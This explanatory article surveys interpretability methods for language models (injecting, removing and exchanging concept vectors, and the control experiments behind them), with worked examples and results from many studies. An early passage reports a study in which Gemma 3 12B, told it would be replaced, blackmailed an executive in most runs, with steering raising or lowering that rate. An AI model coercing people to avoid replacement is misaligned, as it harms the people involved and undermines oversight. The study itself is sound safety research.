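Researchers can instead let the model write and have another language model score the text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at every strength and used a judge model to label whether the concept was present in each reply. Researchers also need to score quality separately, because steering can reduce it. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven kinds of question. For all seven, the output matched the intended kind better as strength increased, but large strengths lowered the score for fluency and format. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered replies scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for replies to a prompt that asked for the trait.

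Text can also carry a concept without naming it. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) injected mathematical concepts into two models, then measured how much of the concept each model's activations contained when it reread its own completed text without the injection. The amount moved in the intended direction for 48 of 53 concepts in the larger model and 36 in the smaller one. The text changed much less. In the smaller model, the concept's name appeared at most once in 10,000 words with or without the injection, so counting concept words would have missed the effect.

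A third option is to measure what the model does in a task. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put Gemma 3 12B in the role of an assistant that learns it will be replaced and that an executive is having an affair. Without an injection, the model blackmailed the executive in 67% of runs. The post then used 20 pairs of sentences to find a direction for "desperate versus calm" and injected it at layer 16. Pushing the model towards calm cut blackmail to 13%, and pushing it equally hard towards desperation raised it to 80%.

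Doubling the push towards desperation then brought blackmail down to zero, but only because the model had mostly stopped making sense. Only 7% of its outputs were still coherent. Each condition had just 15 to 20 runs, so the exact rates are uncertain, although the drop from 67% to 13% is large even for a sample that small.

Yes-or-no answers can be unreliable. Hahami and colleagues found that strong injections in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B made the model more likely to answer "yes" whatever the question.

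### Why a readable direction may have no effect

The blackmail post also reports that, by the end of the model's reasoning, a probe could partly distinguish runs that would lead to blackmail from runs that wouldn't. Subtracting the corresponding direction at three different layers lowered the blackmail rate from 67% to between 53% and 60%, a change within the range of chance. This direction had a cosine of about 0.75 with the "desperate versus calm" direction, which was effective for steering. The author couldn't tell whether the difference came from the emotional part of that direction or from the layer and strength used.

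Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a more general account of such failures. They measure a concept's expression as the total probability of the words associated with it. Just before the model produces probabilities, it has a score for each possible next token. If J describes how small changes to the activation alter those scores, then injecting a small vector v changes them by about Jv. Raising all the scores equally would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the concept gains only if its words' scores rise more than the average. Covariance measures this, and it can be written as a product of three factors:

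change in concept expression ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

In this formula, r is a list with a 1 for each concept word and a 0 for every other word, σ is a standard deviation, and corr is a correlation. All three factors weight each word by its current probability.

- **Capacity**, σ(Jv), is how much the injection changes the scores relative to one another, whichever words benefit. It is low when the later layers barely respond to the direction.
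- **Responsiveness**, σ(r), is how much room the context leaves for the concept. If the concept words have total probability P, it equals √(P(1 − P)). In the tennis example "bread" and "oven" start at 1.1% between them, which gives about 0.10. At 50% it would be 0.5, the maximum.
- **Alignment**, corr(r, Jv), is how well the changes in score favour the concept words over others. If it is negative, the injection suppresses the concept.

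Shafran and Geva tested this account on 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found that capacity was concentrated in a small part of the activation space, equivalent to about 1% of its dimensions. Difference-in-means directions had 26% more capacity than directions found by linear probes. This may help explain why probes in AxBench detected concepts well but steered poorly, since a probe can rely on patterns that have little effect on later layers.

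Responsiveness limited injection just as much. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability an injection added went to tokens that were already among the likeliest 2.5%. Stronger injections sometimes promoted less likely words, but the text then deteriorated. A bread vector should therefore work better in a passage about breakfast than in one about tennis, even if it represents bread equally well in both.

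Alignment varied with the context. Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that would most promote a concept at a particular point in a text, then repeated the calculation in other texts. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in different texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. In one example, a prompt describes box A as blue and box B as green, then asks for the colour of box A. Injecting "green" at the final token had the highest capacity but an alignment of only 0.14. Injecting it at the earlier word "green" had an alignment of 0.88 and 3.2 times the estimated effect on the answer, despite being seven tokens further from the answer.

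They then measured the effect of injections in 16,000 passages of ordinary web text and compared cases where each factor was high or low. With the other two factors high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that injecting a concept made its words less likely. A failed injection in one passage is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction at all.

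The analysis also led to a better probe. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to high-capacity directions, median steering scores rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. But the improved probes often did no better than difference-in-means. The formula is also an approximation for small injections. Because it defines a concept by its words, it applies less directly to a tendency such as blackmail, which a model can express in many ways.

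### An injected mood and a later choice

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether injecting a concept could change a model's behavior after the injection ended. They built a vector for valence, meaning how good or bad a state is, from short first-person passages, half expressing positive states such as contentment and relief and half expressing negative states such as dread and frustration. They computed the vector by difference-in-means, then removed the main directions along which neutral passages varied. They injected it at the middle layer of seven open-weight models. The full dose was the highest strength at which a model still wrote coherently.

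In each session, the model visited two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each. On every visit, it wrote a few sentences about its experience there. Berg and Kaiser injected the vector during visits to one zone but not the other. They then switched the injection off, asked the model which zone it would like to continue in, and measured the difference between the log probabilities of the two names.

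In OLMo 2 32B, Berg and Kaiser's main example, a positive injection made the model favour the injected zone and a negative one made it favour the other. Part of the effect came from the text, in which the model had described one zone more pleasantly. When Berg and Kaiser had the model reread the same conversation without injection, it still favoured the same zone, but less strongly. The rest of the effect had come from the stored keys and values.

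To isolate that part, Berg and Kaiser had each model write all its descriptions without an injection. They then ran the finished text through the model again, adding the vector only during the visits to one zone. The text was now identical in every condition, but the model's choice of zone still shifted with the dose. The shift was clear in five of the seven models, all except Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B. The effect reversed when they asked which zone the model would rather avoid, so the vector had not simply made one zone's name more likely. Most models could also still repeat the descriptions accurately, so the injection probably did not work by damaging their memory of the text.

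Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model mainly treats the injected valence as a property of the place. When the text instead described visits by a person called Maya, injecting the vector during her visits moved the model's choice about as much as before. The injection also changed the model's prediction of what a third person, who had been to neither zone, would choose. The earlier result therefore doesn't show that the models treated the mood as their own, and Berg and Kaiser leave open whether any experience accompanies the injected valence.

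In a further experiment, OLMo 2 32B had a tool that cleared an unexplained "adjustment" to its processing. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under a full negative dose and 21% under a half dose, compared with 4 to 5% under positive doses and about 7% under random directions. In one conversation, it cleared the injection and said in the same turn that it had no personal experiences. The experiment used only one model and didn't separate the influence of the stored keys and values from that of the model's own gloomy text.

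When an injection gives a surprising result, the pattern of the result often points to the cause:

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Strength too low | The text reads as before, though concept words have become slightly more likely |
| Strength too high | The text fills with repeated words or stray punctuation, whatever the prompt |
| Broken text counted as changed behaviour | The behaviour disappears and the coherence score falls with it |
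| Unsuitable layer or token | The same vector works elsewhere in the model or the text |
| Low responsiveness | The injection works only where concept words were already plausible |
| Negative alignment | Concept words become less likely when the vector is added |
| General disturbance | A random direction of the same length has the same effect |
| Push towards "yes" | The model also says yes to questions whose answer is plainly no |
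| Effect carried by the model's own words | The effect remains when the model rereads the text without the injection |

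## Removing a concept, or exchanging it for another

To remove a concept, researchers subtract however much of it is already in the activation. If v̂ is the concept vector rescaled to length 1, they replace the activation h with h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂. This projection keeps the part of h at right angles to the concept vector and discards the rest. Unlike with injection, researchers don't have to choose a strength, because h determines how much to subtract at each token.

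The activation from the tennis passage was h = (2, 5, 1), and the bread direction is v̂ = (0.6, 0, 0.8).

- The activation contains 2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0 units of bread.
- As a vector, that much bread is 2.0 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (1.2, 0, 1.6).
- Subtracting it leaves h′ = (0.8, 5, −0.6), which contains 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 units.

The second number, which represents tennis, stays at 5.

### What to leave in the concept's place

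The average text in this example has −1.0 units of bread, so after the projection the tennis activation still has 1.0 unit more bread than average. Later layers might respond to that difference as if it were a faint trace of bread. Researchers can avoid this with mean replacement (also called mean ablation), which sets the concept to its average value m instead of zero: h′ = h − (h·v̂ − m)v̂. With m = −1.0, they subtract 3.0 units of bread and get (2 − 1.8, 5, 1 − 2.4) = (0.2, 5, −1.4).

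The average depends on the texts used to compute it, so an average over 100 nouns may differ from one over web pages. For a concept with two opposite values, such as singular and plural, the average can also fall between them, at a value that no real sentence produces.

Both methods also affect concepts that overlap with bread. The food direction was (0, 0, 1), so an activation's third number is its amount of food. Projection lowers this number from 1 to −0.6, and mean replacement lowers it to −1.4. If the model then fails a question about dinner, it may normally have used the food concept to answer, rather than the bread concept.

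Projecting out the separated direction (1, 0, 0) instead gives (0, 5, 1), which leaves food at 1. But this activation still has a component of 0.8 along the original bread direction, because it keeps the part that bread shares with food.

### Erasing a concept from every linear classifier

Projecting out one direction may leave the concept readable along another, as in Jiang's example of a fact that a model stores in two numbers. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *Null It Out* by repeating the removal. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects out the direction that classifier uses, and repeats both steps on what remains until new classifiers do no better than guessing. They used it to remove gender information from representations of words and short biographies. But each round also removes anything else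 that lies along the projected-out direction.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaced the repeated training with a single formula. Under the usual training losses, a linear classifier can do better than a constant guess only if the mean activations of the two groups differ. The formula makes the means equal, which erases the concept for all linear classifiers at once.

The bread example shows why this works. The activation for "bread" was (4, 1, 2) and the average for other words was (1, 1, −2). If these are the means of two groups of texts, projecting out the bread direction subtracts 4 units along it from the first and adds 1 unit to the second, so both become (1.6, 1, −1.2). One projection was enough because the bread direction is exactly the direction of the difference between the two means. A probe's weights usually point in a somewhat different direction,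 so projecting them out leaves some of that difference.

Many edits would make the means equal, and LEACE finds the one that changes the activations least on average. Let δ be the difference between the two means, μ the mean over all texts, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the activations vary together. For a concept that is either present or absent, the formula is:

h′ = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

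The fraction in brackets estimates how much the level of the concept in the activation differs from the average, giving less weight to the activation's numbers that vary a lot for other reasons. If all the numbers varied independently and by the same amount, the formula would reduce to mean replacement along δ.

The guarantee applies only to the layer where researchers erase the concept and to texts like those used to calculate the means. Later layers may recompute the concept from other information, so Belrose and colleagues also erased it at every layer in turn, a method they called concept scrubbing.

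In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used erasure to test what a model depends on. They erased grammatical properties from the activations of BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words, and measured how much its word predictions worsened. Erasing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, made the predictions much worse. Erasing information about where phrases begin and end had almost no effect, though probes could detect that information with accuracy well above chance.

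They also compared each erasure with removing the same number of random directions. This control mattered because erasing some properties took hundreds of directions out of 768, enough to harm the model whatever those directions represented.

### Why a removal may have no effect

A model that depends on a concept can still perform normally after researchers remove the concept. One reason is that linear erasure can leave a non-linear trace. Suppose that after erasure, an activation's first number is always 0 except in texts about bread, where it is +3 or −3 equally often. Both groups average 0, so the linear classifiers can't tell them apart, but squaring the number gives 9 for texts about bread and 0 for the others. The small network in each layer is non-linear and could compute something similar, so later layers might still use the concept.

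The model may also represent the concept in more places than the researchers changed. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) examined each number in the residual stream of four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For each concept, they found the numbers that tended to have the same sign across words expressing it. Reversing those signs while the model ran lowered the scores of the concept's words only when they reversed roughly 200 to 500 of them. Reversing the signs of random numbers had no such effect. Someone who had changed only the ten most informative numbers could have concluded that the model didn't use them.

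Forcing the same numbers towards their expected signs did not promote the concept. To make the model write about it, Nalagatla and colleagues had to use a different pattern, derived from the model's final step, which converts numbers into words. The two patterns shared few of their most important numbers. So a set of numbers can be necessary for a concept without being sufficient to produce it.

Facts can also depend on many neurons, which are the units of the small network in each layer. An active neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how active it is. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute to a model's output by switching them off or moving their contributions to other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

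The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so researchers could still interpret the parts of a distributed memory. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Switching off the "John" neuron may change nothing if other neurons also support the answer, even though it normally contributes.

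Larger models need more neurons for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models by keeping only the most active neurons on each token and setting the rest to zero, while allowing prediction error to rise by 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. These figures concern prediction in general, but if individual facts follow the same pattern, removing a few neurons will reveal less in a larger model.

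Later layers can also compensate for what researchers remove. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain attention heads (parallel units within an attention step) copy the name "Mary" into the answer. When the researchers disabled these heads, other heads that had contributed little copied the name instead.

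McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this kind of compensation *The Hydra Effect*, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They also found late layers that normally lower the score of the most likely word. If such a layer lowers the score less after a removal, the model can still give the same answer even if no other component has copied the concept.

Researchers can guard against compensation by repeating the projection at later layers. They can also use clamping, which means recording a concept's values in an undisturbed run, then holding the concept at those values while changing something else. Later layers then can't bring the effect of the change back through that concept.

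### Exchanging one concept for another

When removing a concept makes a model's answers worse, the model may have needed that concept, or the change may have damaged the model more generally. Exchanging the concept for another is a more specific test, because researchers can predict the new answer the model should give. General damage could easily stop a model from saying that a spider has eight legs, but it would be less likely to make the model say six when researchers exchange "spider" for "ant".

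In the worked example, the tennis direction is (0, 1, 0), so the activation (2, 5, 1) contains 2 units of bread and 5 of tennis. Exchanging the two amounts adds 3 units of bread and subtracts 3 of tennis:

(2, 5, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) − 3 × (0, 1, 0) = (3.8, 2, 3.4)

The new activation contains 5 units of bread and 2 of tennis. Its length is still √30 ≈ 5.5, because the two directions are at right angles and both have length 1. The next layer's rescaling therefore doesn't shrink the rest of the activation, as it can after a strong injection. If the directions overlap, researchers have to calculate each one's share of the original activation h before swapping the shares. The shares are c = V⁺h, where V is a matrix whose columns are the two directions and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse. Swapping the two shares gives σ(c), and the new activation is h + V(σ(c) − c).

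*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, applied this formula to the word vectors of the Jacobian lens in Claude models. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 must identify the animal to answer, but "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Exchanging the model's "spider" and "ant" vectors changed its most likely answer from 8 to 6.

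An exchange could also change what the model planned to write. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". Exchanging "fight" for "light" inside the model while it was writing the second line changed the ending to "morning light". The model had replaced "coming" with "morning" to suit a rhyme it had not yet written.

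On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, exchanging that step moved the predicted new answer to first place in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "spider" vector might contain some of the answer "8", in which case the exchange could have changed the answer directly. To test this, the researchers exchanged either the intermediate concept or the answer at different layers. Exchanging the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This supports the view that the model used the concept before it had calculated the answer.

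The same exchange could affect several calculations: when the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent all changed to match. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the predicted answer ranked first in 76, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the size of the exchange. Most failures involved concepts whose word vectors were only weakly present before the exchange. Number words did worst, either because the model handles small numbers differently or because its representation of them doesn't match the vectors for those words.

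The researchers also tested how much of a concept's effect these word vectors account for. For each intermediate concept, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it, then split the resulting vector into a part that a combination of 25 word vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The word-vector part held only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but across 90 prompts, exchanging it produced the predicted answer 61% of the time. Exchanging the remainder produced it 28% of the time, and clamping the word-vector part reduced this to 6%. Most of the remainder's effect therefore depended on later layers turning it back into the form that the word vectors capture.

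### Concepts that take several tokens

The basic Jacobian lens has a vector for "black" and a vector for "hole", but none for "black hole". Adding the two doesn't work, because "hole black" would give the same sum. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) instead ask the model to remember the complete phrase and follow it with an unrelated sentence, "The capital of France is Paris." They record the activations during this sentence, subtract the average activation at each position and combine the results into one vector. Since the sentence is always the same, what remains mostly reflects the phrase that came before it.

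The researchers tested the vectors on 1,200 pairs of sentences to be completed with the same kind of fact but relying on different unstated concepts. For example, one sentence describes the boundary around an object whose gravity is so strong that light can't escape. To complete it with "event horizon", the model must infer "black hole". The researchers removed the sentence's concept and added its partner's, in the amount they had measured in the partner sentence. They did this in both directions, for 2,400 trials on each of five models. An exchange succeeded if the partner's answer was among the ten most likely next tokens and the original answer was not.

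These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with vectors based on the Jacobian lens, as percentages of trials:

| Operation in Gong and colleagues | Partner's answer in top ten | Original answer in top ten | Successful exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one concept and add the other | 45.5 | 17.2 | 38.2 |
| Add only | 39.6 | 38.7 | 22.2 |
| Remove only | 4.0 | 33.1 | 1.7 |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 3.6 | 89.6 | 1.6 |

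Removing the old concept alone pushed the original answer out of the top ten in about two thirds of trials but rarely brought in the partner's answer. Removing the old concept and adding the new one worked best in all five models, with success rates from 15.7% in Qwen3.6 27B to 59.0% in Llama 3.3 70B. In the 70B model, however, adding the new concept alone succeeded in 54.9% of trials.

The top-ten measure is also lenient, since the partner's answer didn't have to become the model's first choice. A failed exchange is also hard to interpret because, as Gong and colleagues point out, a model may complete a sentence without representing the intermediate concept a human reader would expect.

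### A Spanish passage and a French author

Exchanging one concept for another can change a model's answer in one task and have no effect in another that seems to need the same information. The Anthropic researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never named its language, then exchanged the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" at the tokens of the accompanying question.

The model named the language as "French" instead of "Spanish". When asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Its answer for the word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and its answer for the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and it still detected when the researchers had inserted a French sentence into the passage.

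The results were similar across eight passages. The exchange changed nearly all the answers that named the language or used it to find another fact, but had little effect on the continuations or on the detection of a foreign sentence. The Jacobian lens showed the language's name about equally often in all these tasks, so the name's presence didn't reveal whether the model was using it. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face website, describes the result as evidence that the model can use the same fact by two routes.

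The exchange changed one form of the information that the passage was in Spanish, at the tokens of the question, but the model could still use the Spanish words of the passage. The unchanged continuations therefore don't show that the model could write Spanish without representing Spanish. A researcher who tested only the continuation might have wrongly concluded that the "Spanish" vector had no function.

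A similar experiment used the length of lines of text. The researchers exchanged number words in the forties for their counterparts in the sixties at every token. The model's answer to a question about line length changed from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the answer changed from F to S. But when the model continued the text, it still broke the line at about the same place. The lens had shown no number words in that case, so there was almost nothing to exchange. The model must have been tracking line length in some other form.

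### Removing many concepts at once

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines J-space as the part of an activation that a small combination of word vectors can reproduce. To test what depended on it, the researchers identified the 10 most active word vectors at each token and projected them out across a band of layers. They did not remove any word that was among the model's 10 most likely next tokens, because doing so could simply have stopped the model from saying its answer.

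Removal over the widest band of layers reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step. It had almost no effect on answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment or finding an answer in a given passage. Sonnet 4.5 became much worse at translating, summarising and writing sonnets, scoring well below the unaltered Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. On ordinary text, the model remained fluent but sometimes missed what the context implied, such as the nationality of a botanist behind a species name.

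Removing a concept reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. The researchers think the written steps held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

The researchers also removed J-space vectors while models described their stream of consciousness. In Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the descriptions remained coherent but became more mechanical, with much less language about feelings and sensations. Other changes of the same size had little effect. Removing the vectors also reduced this language when the models described another person's experience, such as waiting by the phone for bad news.

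## Checking that a direction means what its label says

Adding a vector may make a model write about loaves, and removing it may have the opposite effect, even if the vector doesn't mean "bread". If the texts about bread were shorter than the comparison texts, the vector may partly represent "short prompts". It may mostly represent "food", as in the earlier example. Or it may represent nothing in particular but disturb the model enough to change its answers. Researchers test these explanations with controls, which repeat the experiment with one thing changed.

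### Five controls

The simplest control is to inject random vectors of the same length as the concept vector, at the same layer and tokens. For the bread vector (3, 0, 4), one control might be (−4, 0, 3), which also has length 5 but is at right angles to it. In a real model, with thousands of numbers per activation, nearly every random vector is almost at right angles to the concept vector. If random vectors change the answers as much as the bread vector does, general disturbance to the model explains the effect. Researchers try several random vectors because a single one may have an unusual effect by chance.

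However, random directions can be too weak a comparison. Shafran and Geva found that later layers respond mainly to a small part of the activation space, and most of a random vector lies outside it. A fairer comparison is a vector for a different concept, built by the same method and rescaled to the same length. If a "gondola" vector doesn't make the model write about loaves, the effect isn't common to all meaningful vectors. To check that the tested vector doesn't just represent food in general, researchers need a vector for another food, such as "rice".

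Next, researchers can shuffle the "bread" and "not bread" labels at random and build a new vector from the resulting groups. This tests whether the extraction method produces an effective vector from any grouping of such texts, perhaps by picking out patterns common to all recipes. It does not rule out that the original vector represents short prompts rather than bread, because shuffling spreads the short texts over both groups, which also removes the difference in length. To rule that out, researchers have to match the lengths of the texts or measure where short texts on other subjects fall along the original vector.

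Asking unrelated questions shows whether the vector changes answers it should leave alone. A researcher might inject the "bread" vector while asking questions such as what the capital of France is, and count how many correct answers become wrong. If the questions are yes-or-no, the correct answer to some of them should be "no". A low count means little by itself, because a vector too weak to have any effect would also leave the answers unchanged.

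Finally, researchers test the vector in new contexts. This can rule out the possibility that it represents something that accompanied bread only in the original texts, such as their length or format. Researchers need to test reading and steering separately.

### Places, people and the categories they belong to

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) applied several of these controls to concepts that belong to larger ones, the way Paris belongs to France. They studied places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in four models.

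The method, linear hierarchical encoding, averages the effects of small changes to an activation into one matrix, as the Jacobian lens does. In a sentence about what Paris is part of, the matrix relates the activation for "Paris" to a later layer's activation for "France". An approximate inverse of the matrix then converts the "France" activation into a direction at the earlier layer that stands for "part of France".

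To test the vectors, the researchers gave the model "Paris is part of", subtracted the France vector from the activation for "Paris" and added the Germany vector. They did this at every layer and counted the change as a success if "Germany" became more probable than "France". To measure side effects, they applied the same kind of change to items that belonged to neither category. For example, if changing France to Germany also stops the model from placing Madrid in Spain, the change is not specific.

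They compared their method with two others: the weights of a linear classifier, and the average activation of the items in each category. These are the shares of cases for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method in Sakata and colleagues | Intended effect | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear hierarchical encoding | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Linear classifier | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Average activation | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Random directions of the same length as the method's changes succeeded in only 0.14% of cases, so the size of the change cannot explain the effect. But to succeed, a random vector would have to push the model towards one particular country, so it could fail this test even if it did a lot of damage. The side effects are therefore important, and about one in five previously correct answers became wrong.

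Linear hierarchical encoding scored 0.21 higher than the classifier on effect and only 0.02 higher on side effects. The average activation had the fewest side effects, but this may be because it changed the model less, since its ratio of effect to side effect was about the same as for linear hierarchical encoding, at 2.7 to 1. The measure of success is lenient, because "Germany" only has to be more probable than "France". In a related test on the same model, the intended category was the most probable of all the answer choices in 31% of cases, up from 1%.

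For the shuffled-label control in this study, the researchers fitted the matrix with correct labels, then shuffled the categories within the same domain and level when they tested it. Accuracy at identifying a category from an activation fell from 0.74–0.84, depending on the model, to below 0.02. The vectors therefore did more than distinguish cities from countries, but this control doesn't show whether vectors built from shuffled labels would also steer the model.

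To test the matrix in new contexts, Sakata and colleagues fitted it on one part of each hierarchy and evaluated it on another. For places, they fitted it on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and evaluated it on Asia and Africa. They also tried matrices from one domain in another. These often still identified the right category, but their steering effect dropped sharply, in some cases almost to zero.

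The study also tested whether a change had the right consequences. The researchers changed the country of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, then asked about its region and continent. The model now ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia, and Africa above Asia. This is better evidence that the vector means "part of Morocco" than a higher probability for the word "Morocco" would be. Where all three answers should have changed, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. Since the continent changed more often than the country, the model can't always have inferred the continent from its new answer about the country.

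### Disease categories in eleven models

In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that represent 17 broad categories of disease. They used eleven open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families and 8,617 hospital discharge notes that professional coders had labelled with a diagnosis. For each category, they compared the average autoencoder features of notes inside and outside it, then converted the difference into a vector.

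The researchers asked each model to choose the right category by letter, and injected that category's vector at the last token. They used half the notes to choose the best layer and strength, and measured the change in the right letter's probability on the other half. This kept the result from looking better just because they tried many settings.

The controls used random directions, vectors for the wrong category and vectors built from shuffled labels. Another control, specific to this test, checked whether the vector might raise the probability of a letter directly without representing any disease. The direction that most directly raises a letter's probability had a cosine of only 0.003 with the category vectors in Qwen3 8B, and injecting it did not reproduce the effect.

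The right vector raised the average probability of the correct letter in all eleven models, though in two of them the increase was too small to distinguish from zero. After the researchers subtracted the average effect of random vectors, the result was positive in nine models, zero in one and slightly negative in one. These are the results, in percentage points, for the eight models in which both vectors were tested at exactly the same setting:

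| Model in Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Right vector | Random vectors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B-A3B, base | 6.9 | −2.5 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4.1 | −1.7 | 5.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B, pretrained | 0.6 | −3.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B, pretrained | 0.2 | −3.2 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
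| MedGemma 27B | 1.9 | −0.6 | 2.5 |

Random vectors made several models worse, so the difference between the right vector and a random one can overstate how much the right vector helped. In the pretrained Gemma 3 27B, the right vector hardly helped, and almost all of the 3.3-point difference came from random vectors doing harm. This shows that the category vector disrupts the model less than a random one does, which is weaker evidence than an improvement. The Qwen results are more convincing because the right vector clearly helped.

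In a second experiment, three models wrote their own diagnoses for 1,624 notes while the researchers injected a vector at every token. The vector for the correct category added between 1.1 and 2.3 correct diagnoses per hundred notes. Random vectors did not help, and vectors for the wrong category made the results worse, so adding medical content in general does not explain the gain. The gain was small, and in one model it could have been due to chance.

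The researchers also counted how many answers changed at all. In Gemma 3 4B, injecting the vector at a strength that worked for Qwen changed only 13 of the 1,624 answers, compared with 12 for a random vector. Without this count, they could have mistaken an injection that was too weak for evidence against the vector.

High accuracy at telling the categories apart could also have come from the length of the notes or the presence of disease names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore took the ten best autoencoder features for each category and counted how many were active on other texts. In the Qwen models, notes from a neighbouring category activated on average fewer than one of the ten. Since these were also full discharge notes, length alone can't explain the features. A diagnosis without its note activated between 2.0 and 2.7. The researchers conclude that the features respond to the clinical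 account rather than to isolated terms, but a diagnosis is only a few words long, so it also has fewer tokens on which a feature could activate.

The Qwen vectors kept between 45% and 86% of their above-chance ability to distinguish the categories when applied to a new context, questions written by patients. The test covered reading but not steering.

### Activations the model never produces by itself

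Even when all these controls succeed, an injection may push the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce, where its behavior reveals little about how it normally works. The tennis example added a vector of length 10 to an activation of length 5.5, so this is a realistic concern.

Even combining values from normal activations can produce an activation outside the normal range. Suppose all normal activations for some concept lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found such departures with three common methods, including one that shifts activations along a difference between means.

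Some departures from normal activations are harmless because the abnormal part doesn't affect what later layers compute. Others activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues cite a case that Makelov and colleagues constructed in 2023, in which changing part of an activation produced the expected answer through such a pathway.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number of an activation is 1 for texts about bread and −1 for other texts, but later layers ignore it. The second number is 0 for every ordinary text, but later layers would write "bread" if it became positive. The model normally recognises bread by some other number altogether. A researcher who doesn't know this tests the direction (0.6, 0.8):

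- The activation for tennis is (−1, 0), which measures −0.6 along the direction.
- The activation for bread is (1, 0), which measures 0.6.
- To give tennis the bread value, the researcher adds 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.72, 0.96).
- The result is (−0.28, 0.96), and the model writes "bread".

The direction detects bread correctly, but through a number that has no effect on the answer. Changing the direction produces the right answer by changing a second number, which never varies in ordinary text. Even removing the direction would raise this second number from 0 to 0.48.

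Such cases may be rare in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested this by adding hidden pathways to four models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, so the researchers knew exactly which interventions depended on them. In one task, the interventions changed whether the model continued "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

Measuring how far an altered activation lay from ordinary ones did not identify the misleading successes. On the pronoun task, the usual distance measures did worse than chance in all four models, because interventions that used a hidden pathway tended to stay closer to ordinary activations. An intervention that changes activations only slightly may therefore still work through an unnatural mechanism.

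Liu and Chen had more success by looking at later layers. They kept each neuron's activation there within its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This worked well when a hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of activations was abnormal.

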